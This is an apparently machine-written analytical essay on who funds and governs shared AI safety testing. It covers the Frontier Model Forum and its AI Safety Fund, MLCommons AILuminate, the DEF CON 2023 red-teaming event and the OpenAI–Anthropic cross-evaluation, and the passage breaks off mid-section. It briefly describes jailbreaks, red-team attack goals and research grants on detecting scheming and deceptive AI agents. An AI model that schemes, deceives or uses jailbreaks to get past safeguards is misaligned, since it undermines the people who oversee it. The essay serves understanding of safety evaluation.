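# Shared bodies for AI safety testing: who pays, who governs, and why developers take part

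## Shared safety testing and the incentive to let others pay

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or of how it behaves when someone tries to make it do so. An evaluator might check whether a model gives working help with a biological weapon, or have it attack a simulated company network and record how far it gets. Much of the work is red-teaming, which means trying to make a model fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. Developers, the companies that train and release advanced models, run many of these tests themselves, and outside organisations called third-party evaluators run others.

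Industry forums, benchmark consortia, government institutes and non-profit evaluators all now test models from more than one developer. A pooled evaluation body tests models, or pays for tests, on behalf of several developers or the public, using shared money, staff, access or methods. There are several reasons to want one. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points to the conflict of interest when companies assess their own models, and to how much skill and inside information the work demands. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) also criticises the waste when organisations spend heavily on red-teaming and monitoring but each solves the same problem alone, so that nothing accumulates in a common stock.

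Funding a pooled body is difficult because a developer can use much of what it produces without contributing anything, which economists call free-riding. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this idea to AI safety as a whole. Safety benefits everyone, but the company that takes the precautions pays for them, so each actor may hold back and benefit from what others spend. How far that holds for testing depends on what the testing body produces.

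### What a test produces

An evaluation involves three separate products: a method, a result and the evaluator's capacity. The method consists of the tasks or questions, the scoring rules, the software that runs the model through them and the written procedure. The result is a finding about one model at one date. The capacity consists of trained people and their hours, plus the secure computers and rooms that tests of dangerous capabilities require. Discussions of "funding evaluations" tend to treat these as one product, but a developer has a different reason to pay for each.

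Economists sort goods by two properties. In 1954 Paul Samuelson defined a collective good as one where each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good", a property now known as non-rivalry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, which quotes the definition, credits Richard Musgrave with the other property, excludability, which is whether a supplier can keep people out. One party can use a public good without reducing it for others, and nobody can keep non-payers out. Members can share a club good and exclude everyone else. Combining the two properties gives four types of good, and safety testing includes something of each type.

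| | One party's use leaves less for others | One party's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **The supplier can keep others out** | Private good: an evaluator's week spent on one model | Club good: a secret test set that members share |
| **The supplier cannot keep others out** | Common resource: the freshness of published test questions | Public good: a published testing procedure |

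A published method is the clearest public good of the three products. Once a body describes how to test a model for hacking ability, any developer can copy the procedure, including one that thinks funding the body is a waste of money. The specific test questions are less clearly a public good because they wear out. Esposito and Zhang write a question's power to tell models apart as *d* = φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*), where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best current models, and *z*, between 0 and 1, is the question's exposure to training data or to developers who tune for the test. The function φ peaks where difficulty matches capability, so a question loses power when models outgrow it. A *z* of 0.5 halves a question's power at any level of difficulty. Developers who train on a public test, even by accident, therefore make it less useful to others.

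*The Benchmark Ceiling* proposes keeping live questions secret and publishing everything about how the institution runs, including who governs it, how it picks evaluators and how it checks for leaks. Esposito and Zhang assume that leaked items lower a test's validity and that open procedures raise it, but they don't measure either effect. The assumption about leaks seems safe. Secrecy also turns the question set into a club good, which the body can withhold from non-payers. The Stanford entry describes the same change in radio, which was a public good until technology let broadcasters shut people out.

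The evaluator's capacity is best seen as a club good with crowding. A secure facility costs much the same whether it serves two developers or five, so each new member lowers the others' share of the cost, but with too many members they queue for the same staff in the weeks before a release. James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs addresses this trade-off by solving for the best number of members and the best quantity of the shared good together, as an introduction to his work from Essential Scholars (2023) explains. A club can also charge members different prices. *Retrospectives*, an article on Buchanan in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes clubs as his answer to Samuelson, a way to let each person pay what the good is worth to them.

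The result of a safety test mainly benefits the developer whose model was tested. That developer learns of a flaw before its customers do, or gets a clean report to show them. If the result is published, buyers, regulators and rivals with similar flaws get some of the benefit, but a rival can't use a report on someone else's model as evidence about its own. A developer will therefore often pay for a result out of self-interest alone. Free-riding is a greater problem for testing methods. Testing capacity falls between the two, depending on whether the shared body turns away developers that don't pay.

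### Olson's argument about groups

The standard account of why groups under-provide shared goods comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, contrary to what many social scientists had assumed. In a large group, each member gets the benefit whether or not it contributes, and its own contribution makes no visible difference, so a rational, self-interested member keeps its money even when all members agree on the goal. A selective incentive, which is a benefit or penalty that depends on whether a member contributed, gives each member a private reason to contribute. A union has such an incentive if it can make membership a condition of employment. Professional associations also have them. In *collective action*, an entry in an economics dictionary, Olson (2008) observed that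 these associations reward members with certification, referrals, insurance and access to publications.

Only a handful of developers work at the frontier, and Olson argued that small groups differ from large ones. If a good costs *C* and is worth *V* to the group, a member who receives a fraction *F* of that value gains from paying for the whole good alone when *F* is greater than *C*/*V*. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". For example, if a testing body costs $20 million and is worth $30 million to the industry, one developer would fund it alone if it received more than two-thirds of the benefit. The others would then pay nothing, a tendency Olson described as the exploitation of the great by the small. Blomquist and colleagues raise the same possibility for powerful states, which might supply safety standards for their own reasons and benefit everyone else.

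If no developer has a share that large, the group is what Olson called "intermediate". No member will pay for the good alone, but the group is small enough that members would notice if one didn't contribute. The theory doesn't firmly predict whether such a group will provide the good. If it does, it will need some coordination and will probably provide less than the best amount. This is a fair description of AI developers' position, and a reason not to assume that free-riding is inevitable.

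### Five developers and a shared budget

Suppose five equal developers share a testing body, and each dollar paid to it returns 30 cents of value to each of them, whoever paid. The total return on each dollar is $1.50, so the spending is worthwhile for the group. If one developer pays $4 million, it creates $6 million of value but gets back only $1.2 million, leaving it $2.8 million worse off than if it had kept the money.

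What the others do makes no difference to that loss. The table gives one developer's net position in millions of dollars.

| Other developers that pay $4 million | If it pays | If it does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

In every row, a developer does better by $2.8 million if it stays out. All five can work this out, so none pays and each ends with zero, although each would have had $2 million if all had paid. Paying becomes rational only if it also brings a private benefit, unavailable to non-payers, worth more than $2.8 million. In general, the private benefit has to exceed the payment multiplied by one minus the payer's own return per dollar. A developer that got back 60 cents on the dollar would need only $1.6 million in private benefit, which also helps explain why the biggest beneficiaries tend to pay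 first.

People in laboratory experiments cooperate more than the table suggests. In the usual experiment, which the Stanford entry describes, ten students each get €10, put any part of it into a common pot, and share the doubled pot equally. If everyone contributed everything, each would leave with €20, but if only one student kept their money, that student would leave with €28. Contributions typically total between 40% and 60% of the best possible amount. They fall as the game is repeated and rise when players can talk face to face. Students playing for small stakes are weak evidence of how companies with investors would behave, though a willingness to pay as long as others pay could carry over to a few firms whose staff know one another.

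Developers lose the incentive to free-ride if the body is set up only when all of them pay. Suppose it costs $20 million and is worth $6 million to each of the five developers. The organisers ask each developer for $4 million and refund any payments if one declines. If the other four pay, a developer gains $2 million by paying and nothing by refusing. If any of the others refuses, the body never opens, and the developer ends at zero whether it paid or not. Paying is therefore never worse than refusing, and it is better when all the others pay. Full cooperation still earns each developer $2 million, as before, but a free-rider can no longer collect $4.8 million.

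The plan can still fail if two developers expect each other to refuse, because neither then loses anything by refusing. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposes adding a bonus to the refund, as described in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017). In his example, ten people each value a good at $100, and the good costs $800. An entrepreneur promises to supply it if all ten pay $80, and otherwise to return the money with a bonus. If each of the five developers were promised a $200,000 bonus on failure, a developer that expected the plan to collapse would have a reason to sign. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, showed formally that contributing becomes the best choice whatever the others do. If everyone sees this, the plan succeeds and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public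 Goods*, also disputed the view that free-riding necessarily makes private provision inefficient, using a simple game where earlier theorists had used elaborate ones.

All of this depends on each payment being necessary. Suppose the body could run just as well on $16 million, so that any four payers would suffice. If four developers pay, the fifth gets $6 million without paying, compared with $2 million if it pays. If only three others pay, it does better by paying, because the body can't open otherwise. Each developer would therefore prefer that the other four pay. If they cannot coordinate and each pays with the same probability, paying and refusing do equally well when that probability is two-thirds. At that rate, at least four of the five pay only about 46% of the time, so the body would fail to open more often than not, even though all five want it.

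Real testing bodies look more like this second case, since most could do useful work on four-fifths of their planned budget. Organisers who had collected four contributions would be reluctant to return them, and developers know that, so they would doubt a threat to cancel. Olson also objected to the all-or-nothing rule itself. If one member can block the project, it can hold out for a better deal. In the example, a holdout could insist on paying nothing, and the others would still gain by agreeing, since each would pay $5 million for something worth $6 million to each of them. But every member can hold out in the same way, and Olson thought the good would then probably not be provided at all. Fixed terms and a deadline would help, but they would not do much about a sixth developer that enters the market a year later and uses the published methods for free.

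### Private benefits that might tip the balance

If all-or-nothing schemes are fragile, shared testing must rely mostly on private benefits to motivate developers to contribute. Four are often suggested: credibility with buyers and investors, goodwill from regulators, expertise, and influence over standards. Each is a reason to contribute only if a developer that contributed nothing would go without it.

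Credibility gives developers a reason to pay if the body reserves something visible for contributors, such as a test report or certificate that a bank or hospital wants to see before it buys. If the body tests every major model regardless of who paid, a free-rider gets the same report. Regulatory goodwill also only partly depends on contributing. An official may well remember which companies helped, but if joint testing persuades a legislature to hold off on stricter rules, all companies in the industry benefit, whether or not they contributed.

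Expertise is more private than it seems. Anyone can use a published method, but the engineers who helped build it learned it months before others did, and they know why earlier versions failed and which results to distrust. Influence over standards is the most selective of the four and the most troubling. Esposito and Zhang model a company that can put effort into shifting a benchmark's weights towards tasks its own models do well. The incentive to do so grows with the stakes attached to the score and with how easily outsiders can sway the design. They add that the more common route is probably to influence which capabilities are tested at all. A developer can therefore have an excellent reason to pay for a say in the design, even though that influence gives others little reason to trust the result.

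British lighthouses are an old precedent for tying a shared good to a private one. Ships could not be made to pay for seeing a lighthouse, but they needed somewhere to dock, so much of the lighthouses' money came from dues charged at the ports. Similarly, a testing body could publish its methods and charge for test slots. It would take evidence from actual developers to establish whether any of the four benefits is worth the equivalent of $2.8 million to one of them.

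### Who pays the judge

The private value of a result also creates a conflict of interest. Under an issuer-pays arrangement, the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. The name comes from credit ratings, where the issuer of a bond pays an agency to rate it. The agency wants the next contract, and the issuer can take its business to a more lenient rival. A developer has the same leverage when it chooses its evaluator and buys evaluations one at a time. The evaluator can favor the developer without lying, by running fewer tests, choosing milder ones, or wording a finding gently. Economists have tested how this leverage affects auditors of industrial pollution.

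Pooling money can weaken each developer's hold over its evaluators as well as spread the cost. If five developers pay equal shares into a common fund, and the fund's managers assign the evaluators, a developer unhappy with a verdict can threaten to withdraw only a fifth of the budget and can't choose a more lenient evaluator. This protection depends above all on whether payments are fixed in advance and whether payers can vote on assignments. It also guards only against pressure from one developer at a time. All five may prefer easy tests, and a fund they jointly control would help them get those tests.

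That worry is half of the case for public money. The other half is that private producers would invest less in valid tests than society should, as Esposito and Zhang show by comparing the two. Society should spend until the last dollar yields a dollar of value to everyone, but a private producer keeps only a fraction α of that value, so it stops earlier. Replacing tests also gets more expensive, because old questions become too easy for newer models and few experts can write harder ones. In data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI work, people on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than people on the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that such experts are scarce, but it is weaker evidence of how fast costs will rise, because it compares tasks rather than points in time.

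Esposito and Zhang conclude that governments should fund evaluation infrastructure as they fund measurement institutes such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States, and legally insulate it from the companies being tested. John Stuart Mill used the same reasoning in 1848 when he argued that nobody would build lighthouses out of self-interest unless a compulsory levy paid them back. The usual objections also apply, since a government can't observe what testing is worth to each developer, and developers have reason to understate it if their bill depends on the answer. Esposito and Zhang list the value of α among the open questions, so their model gives the direction of the shortfall but not its size. The nearest evidence that the Stanford entry reports gives little support to the fear that public money would simply replace private money. For American public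 radio, each government dollar displaced 12 to 19 cents of private giving. Public funding also doesn't require public employees to do the work. Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish evaluations that a government develops itself from those it develops with contractors and those that third parties develop on grants.

### Money and access

Developers can give money or make in-kind contributions, which are model access, computing credits, data or staff time. Access can matter more than all the rest. If one developer withholds $4 million, another developer, a foundation or a government can replace it, but nobody else can supply access to that developer's unreleased model. An evaluator without pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its public release, has to wait and test what customers already have. The depth of access also matters, because evaluators can find things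 they would miss in the public product if they have a version with its safeguards switched off, or records of how the model behaved in training.

The five-developer example leaves out access to the models being tested. A developer that pays its $4 million but refuses access helps build methods for everyone else, while its own model goes unexamined. The public may gain more from a developer that pays nothing but opens its systems for a month. Granting access takes staff time, can delay a launch and risks a leak. These burdens fall on the developer, while much of the reassurance goes to other people, so developers have the same incentive to withhold access as to withhold money.

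The need for access also brings back the dependence on developers that pooled money was meant to remove. A developer that can end an evaluator's access can put pressure on it even if the evaluator takes none of its money. Esposito and Zhang count access, along with employment and funding, among the ties between most producers of frontier tests and the systems they evaluate. Even a government institute with secure public funding needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, unless the law gives it a right of access.

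## The Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. In their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, they said it would advance technical evaluations and benchmarks to benefit the whole field. Six large companies now fund it, much like the five developers in the earlier example, but their money doesn't buy tests of their models. The Forum writes guidance, pays other organisations to develop testing methods, and passes confidential information about threats between its members. Outsiders can read the guidance and use some of the methods for free. Only members get the confidential information, so access to it is the most likely self-interested reason to join.

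### Members, fees and votes

Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the Forum to six members, and membership has not grown since. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six companies in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also show a safety record: published guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and support for safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years. While it lasts, this commitment limits the threat of a sudden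 withdrawal.

The Frontier Model Forum's safety criteria could make membership a credential, which would be a selective incentive of the kind Olson described. But outsiders have little information with which to verify that credential. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum said both had to demonstrate a record of building safety measures into their development process, but it gave no details of the evidence.

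Members also control the organisation. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, it is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and similar business groups, and is overseen by an operating board of members' representatives. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* names six board members, one from each company. Most hold policy jobs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The founders had also planned an advisory board, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the operating board.

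Small membership fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Programmes accounted for 55% to 61% of spending in those two years, and administration for most of the rest. The annual report gives only totals, so each member's fee is unknown, but an equal split of the 2025 revenue would be $500,000 each. At the 30-cent return assumed in the five-developer example, a member would gain from paying that fee if its private benefit were worth more than $350,000. For companies of this size, almost any benefit would be worth that much, even good publicity. Their willingness to pay the fee is therefore poor evidence that they would share the cost of an expensive testing body.

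### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum contributes to testing mainly through the AI Safety Fund, a separate pool of money for outside researchers that dates from October 2023. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives its size as more than $10 million, while the annual report gives $12 million. The four founding companies contributed, along with the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and the grant-makers Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

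The Forum does not publish each donor's share of the AI Safety Fund, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers or philanthropies paid for most of it. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to its £27 million fund for alignment research. That contribution is worth more than half of the AI Safety Fund. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum after the AI Safety Fund had started and are not on its list of supporters, but they can still use the methods it pays for.

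The Meridian Institute, another non-profit, managed the fund at first, and an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the administration as independent. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over direct management.

The fund awarded its first round of grants to researchers it had approached. *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, published by the Frontier Model Forum in April 2024, called for new ways to evaluate frontier models, including red-teaming and benchmarks, and promised to make the results public. Twelve recipients shared $4 million for work on biological safety tests, methods for assessing dangerous capabilities and ways to detect deceptive behaviour by models.

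The fund's second round was an open call for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The call closed in January 2025, while Meridian was still in charge, but the Forum made the awards that November. It chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals and gave them about $5.2 million in total. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the review as rigorous but does not name the reviewers. Apollo Research, which was a non-profit evaluator when the fund launched, received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents using only their outward behaviour. Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. Other grants went to the company Faculty AI for automated red-teaming of biological risks and to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign for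 tests of computer-using agents.

Two of the fund's grants have produced finished or nearly finished products. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, used its grant for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting practical work with viruses, many with original laboratory images. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain it, and the annual report mentions no requirement that a team's employer be a donor. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, arranged by the steps an attacker would need to take. At the time of the report, it had not released them, pending a review of whether publication would be dangerous.

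The fund has paid for testing methods, where free-riding is the greatest problem, so the donors deserve credit for contributing at all. But it looks more like a one-time collection than a lasting source of money. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million of the $12 million before running costs. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrowly defined projects and mentions no new contributions in its account of the fund.

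### Threat information for members only

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to frontier AI. Under the agreement, described in the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members may share vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards); threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a developer's systems; and evidence that a model has worrying capabilities, for instance in weapons development or hacking.

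Competitors that share confidential information risk breaking antitrust law, and each has trade secrets to protect. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers to define the scope of information sharing and its legal protections. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all tied to safety or security. A member that learns of a new jailbreak may use it to design evaluations, train its model to resist the attack or search its own systems for the same weakness.

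This makes the information a club good, which the Forum can withhold from companies that haven't joined. A developer outside the Forum might discover the same jailbreak only after someone had used it against its customers. The strength of this incentive to join depends on what members actually share.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. The Forum's *Privacy Notice* also lists safety classifiers, programs that flag dangerous requests or answers, among the material shared, and says some exchanges may include users' prompts and the model's replies. In May 2026 the Forum wrote that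 the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

All of this evidence comes from the Forum itself, and none of it includes the number of exchanges or an example of an attack that a warning prevented. It makes sense to keep live vulnerabilities secret, but it is less clear why the Forum couldn't publish how many warnings each member had sent or how quickly the others acted on them.

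Such figures would matter because members can free-ride on one another. Sharing is voluntary, so a company could collect warnings from five rivals and send few of its own. Reporting a weakness takes work and exposes the sender, and the Forum acknowledges that companies share less when they fear legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. But six companies whose specialists deal with one another regularly should notice if one never contributes, which is the advantage Olson saw in small groups. A private channel may also make cautious companies more forthcoming. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that legal and communications staff might let researchers share sensitive safety work with other developers even if they would not let them publish it.

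The Forum intends to try sharing information voluntarily with frontier developers that are not members. This would improve safety, since warnings are easy to pass on and more models would benefit. It would also weaken the incentive to pay the membership fee, unless non-members had to supply information in return.

Members may also have a more commercial reason to value the channel. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to help detect adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. An unnamed source in the article said US officials estimate that the practice costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. That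 estimate is hard to check, but if sharing information prevented even a thousandth of the loss, the savings would cover most or all of the Forum's annual budget.

Meserole treats distillation as a safety problem because the copied model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. His argument is reasonable even though developers also have a commercial motive to prevent copying, but that motive makes it harder to tell why they take part. The case suggests that they cooperate readily when the same information protects both the public and their revenue. It provides little evidence of how they would behave when safety reduces their sales.

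### Size, testing and enforcement

The sums are tiny beside what members spend on AI. Meta said in July 2026 that its AI-related investments could reach $145 billion that year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic*. At that rate, Meta alone would spend the equivalent of the whole AI Safety Fund in about 45 minutes, and of the Forum's 2025 revenue in about 11. That investment covers far more than research, so members' own testing budgets would be a fairer comparison. Even so, a lack of money among donors is unlikely to explain the fund's small size.

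The Forum does not appear to test models itself either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026, on subjects such as biological risk thresholds and third-party assessments, but no test results for any model. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a more recent project that comes closer to testing, a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Assessors score what abilities the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily someone could discover it. The Forum plans to test the scale by checking whether different assessors reach similar ratings, but developers or outside researchers would still have to find the jailbreaks.

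The Forum's power over its members is also limited. Companies must meet its safety criteria to join, but neither its membership page nor its account of its governance describes a penalty for a member that later abandons its safety reviews. Any penalty would presumably need support from a board on which the offending company has a seat. Expelling the company would cut it off from the warnings that members share, but the remaining members would lose its warnings and its fee. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (September 2026).

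Several important companies are not members of the Forum. Executives from xAI and Nvidia signed a White House commitment on AI safeguards in September 2026 alongside those of four Forum members, but neither company belongs. Apple has never joined, and there are no Chinese members. Capability alone probably doesn't explain every absence, because the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, a definition deliberately broader than the current state of the art. The Forum's published record doesn't show who has applied, so readers can't tell whether the absent companies were turned away or saw no reason to join.

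### Who oversees the overseers

Critics questioned the founders' motives from the beginning. In PhoneArena's *Apple stays still as Google, Microsoft commit to control AI* (2023), the computational linguist Emily Bender described such industry pledges as "an attempt to avoid regulation" and argued that governments should impose the rules. If she is right, members are paying in large part for goodwill from regulators, though companies outside the Forum get much of it without paying.

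The Forum replies that it exists to provide public benefits and does not lobby. Meserole told the House subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures. But in the same testimony he advised policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels, including the Forum's, before creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law. The Forum has also filed five public comments with US government bodies since September 2024, several of them on draft testing and risk guidance. None of this is improper, and officials need technical advice from people who have worked with these models. Whether or not it counts as lobbying, it gives members a collective voice in the standards that will apply to them, which is a benefit of joining.

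The Forum's structure gives more reason for concern than its members' motives, which outsiders can't observe. Developers fund the Forum, fill its board and, since Meridian closed, oversee the organisation that manages the AI Safety Fund. The risk of a biased verdict is modest while the fund pays for methods, because no grantee decides whether a donor's model is safe to release. Members' influence over which subjects receive funding is harder to rule out. The fund has concentrated on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, in keeping with the Forum's stated mission, and a researcher interested in other harms would need another funder. The conflict of interest would be much greater if the fund began paying for assessments of members' own models, as some have proposed, while those members still controlled the board.

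## MLCommons, the DEF CON exercise and rivals testing each other's models

The Frontier Model Forum pays for testing methods but publishes no test results for any model. Developers have shared testing in other ways. Some work through MLCommons, a consortium that writes benchmarks. Eight developers let the public test their models at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

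### MLCommons and its members

MLCommons is a non-profit that became known for MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, and later began working on safety. MLCommons' *Our Members* gives the membership as more than 125 companies, academics and researchers, and describes the organisation as community-funded. Academics, individuals and small startups join for free, so larger organisations pay the dues.

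A company with at least 500 full-time employees pays $90,000 a year for MLCommons membership, plus a one-time initiation fee of $90,000, according to MLCommons' *Get Involved*. Both fees were $75,000 in an earlier price list, MLCommons' *Join Our Community*. Members can join any of the working groups that design the tests, vote, seek to chair a group, submit systems for public results and have their logo on the website. Companies on the US government's export-restriction lists may join but can take part only in open projects, which limits some Chinese developers.

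In a group this large, the private benefits of membership have to be worth nearly the whole $90,000. Olson argued that such groups survive by selling their members something else and using the proceeds to pay for the shared good. MLCommons seems to work this way. A chip maker may join to publish its MLPerf results, and its dues then help support an organisation that also tests chatbots for safety.

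Members' staff also contribute labour. MLCommons released a trial safety benchmark, version 0.5, in 2024, and its makers listed the ways it could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on those faults for the next version, AILuminate, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). If each gave only a month, that would be eight years of skilled work, worth far more than any one member's dues. They also found many new faults, not all of which had a known remedy. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) lists contributors from Nvidia, Meta, Google DeepMind and Qualcomm, along with universities, the research organisation RAND and the European Commission's AI Office. MLCommons invited specialist suppliers to bid for paid work writing the prompts, so developers did not have to write the questions their own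 models would face.

### Hidden prompts and official grades

AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to prompts in 12 hazard categories, which range from violent crime and weapons of mass destruction to defamation and unqualified medical advice. Each test is a single prompt and reply, and a group of evaluator models judges the reply. The English version has about 24,000 prompts. Half are practice prompts, and MLCommons publishes a sample of 1,200 of them. It keeps the other half hidden and uses them for the official grades.

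A developer that has never paid MLCommons can download the published sample of prompts, find where its model fails and retrain the model. It can also train on the prompts themselves, so buyers can learn little from any score it reports on them.

The official grade is more believable because it is based on the hidden prompts. Only MLCommons can run these prompts, so it can limit the service to members or charge for it, which would give a developer a private reason to pay.

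The grades compare a system with a reference made from small, openly available models from late 2024. The last column below uses a hypothetical example in which the reference gave unacceptable answers to 600 of 12,000 hidden prompts.

| Grade | Unacceptable answers | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of prompts | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's rate | 12 to 299 |
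| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference's rate | 300 to 900 |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference's rate | 901 to 1,800 |
| Poor | More than three times the reference's rate | More than 1,800 |

A grade of Good therefore means just that a system is about as safe as a small open model from 2024. Only Excellent has a fixed standard, and no system met it in the first results, published in December 2024. Claude 3.5 and smaller models from Google and Microsoft received Very Good. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model received Good, and OLMo, a research model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, received Poor.

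Readers can't tell from these grades which developers contributed. MLCommons can test a commercial model through the interface customers use, and it can download an open model and run it on its own computers. Grading only members' models would give developers a stronger reason to join, but buyers would then have no grades for other models, which would probably include the worst ones.

In 2025 MLCommons added a French version of AILuminate and, in October, a trial test of jailbreaks, in which known attack techniques cut the share of safe answers from text models by about 20 percentage points on average. In 2026 it still counts risk and reliability among its main lines of work. But developers have long since replaced the models in the first results, so AILuminate will be useful to buyers only if newer models keep being tested. The benchmark also covers only part of what worries governments,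 because a single exchange with a chatbot can't show whether an AI agent would break into a company's network.

### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023, anyone attending DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, could queue to attack some of the best-known language models. AI Village, a volunteer community at the convention, organised the event with Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models, and the data company Scale AI provided the testing platform. The White House had announced the exercise that May, on the day Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies, so a large developer that refused to take part would have been conspicuous.

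Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make a false claim about a public figure. Participants didn't know whose model they were attacking. The organisers reported in 2024 that 2,244 people had held 17,469 conversations with the models. Judges accepted 2,702 of those conversations, about 15%, as successful attacks. That figure is a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use, since people were trying to break them and many were beginners. False arithmetic and geography were among the easiest failures to produce. The organisers also found that successful attacks were often hard to tell apart from ordinary requests, such as asking a model to play a role.

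Developers risked little in the DEF CON exercise. Most of the models they provided were already on sale, and the published findings didn't rank developers by name. In return they got thousands of attempted attacks on their models by outsiders, and credit from the White House for taking part. A developer that stayed away could still read about the attacks that worked, but it missed the attempts on its own model and the official approval. The approval was probably the stronger attraction.

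Later exercises were smaller and drew fewer developers. When AI Village ran a second one at DEF CON in August 2024, 495 people tested a single model, OLMo. In an improved format, participants wrote reports showing where the model departed from its documentation, and the best reports earned cash. Other exercises tested some of the original companies' models. One with the US standards institute that October included Meta's Llama, and one run by the Singapore government later in the year used models from Anthropic, Cohere and Meta.

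No later event brought the original eight developers together again. This is consistent with White House attention having drawn them in, though by 2024 the largest developers also had private red-teaming programmes and may have felt less need for a crowd of outside testers. The later line-ups don't necessarily show which developers chose to take part, because Llama and OLMo are free to download and organisers can test them without much help from their developers.

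### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results on 27 August, and OpenAI published its own the same day.

The companies traded access and staff time. Each let the other use its publicly released models through its developer interface (API) and relaxed some of the safety filters outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. The models' training to refuse dangerous requests stayed in place. Neither company gave the other access to an unreleased model, and Anthropic ran no tests that depended on reading a model's private reasoning. The two exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of misunderstandings.

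Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. An automated auditor built on Claude did much of the work, playing the part of users and inventing situations for the model under test. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model had produced them. Each misuse score was an average over about 1,250 conversations.

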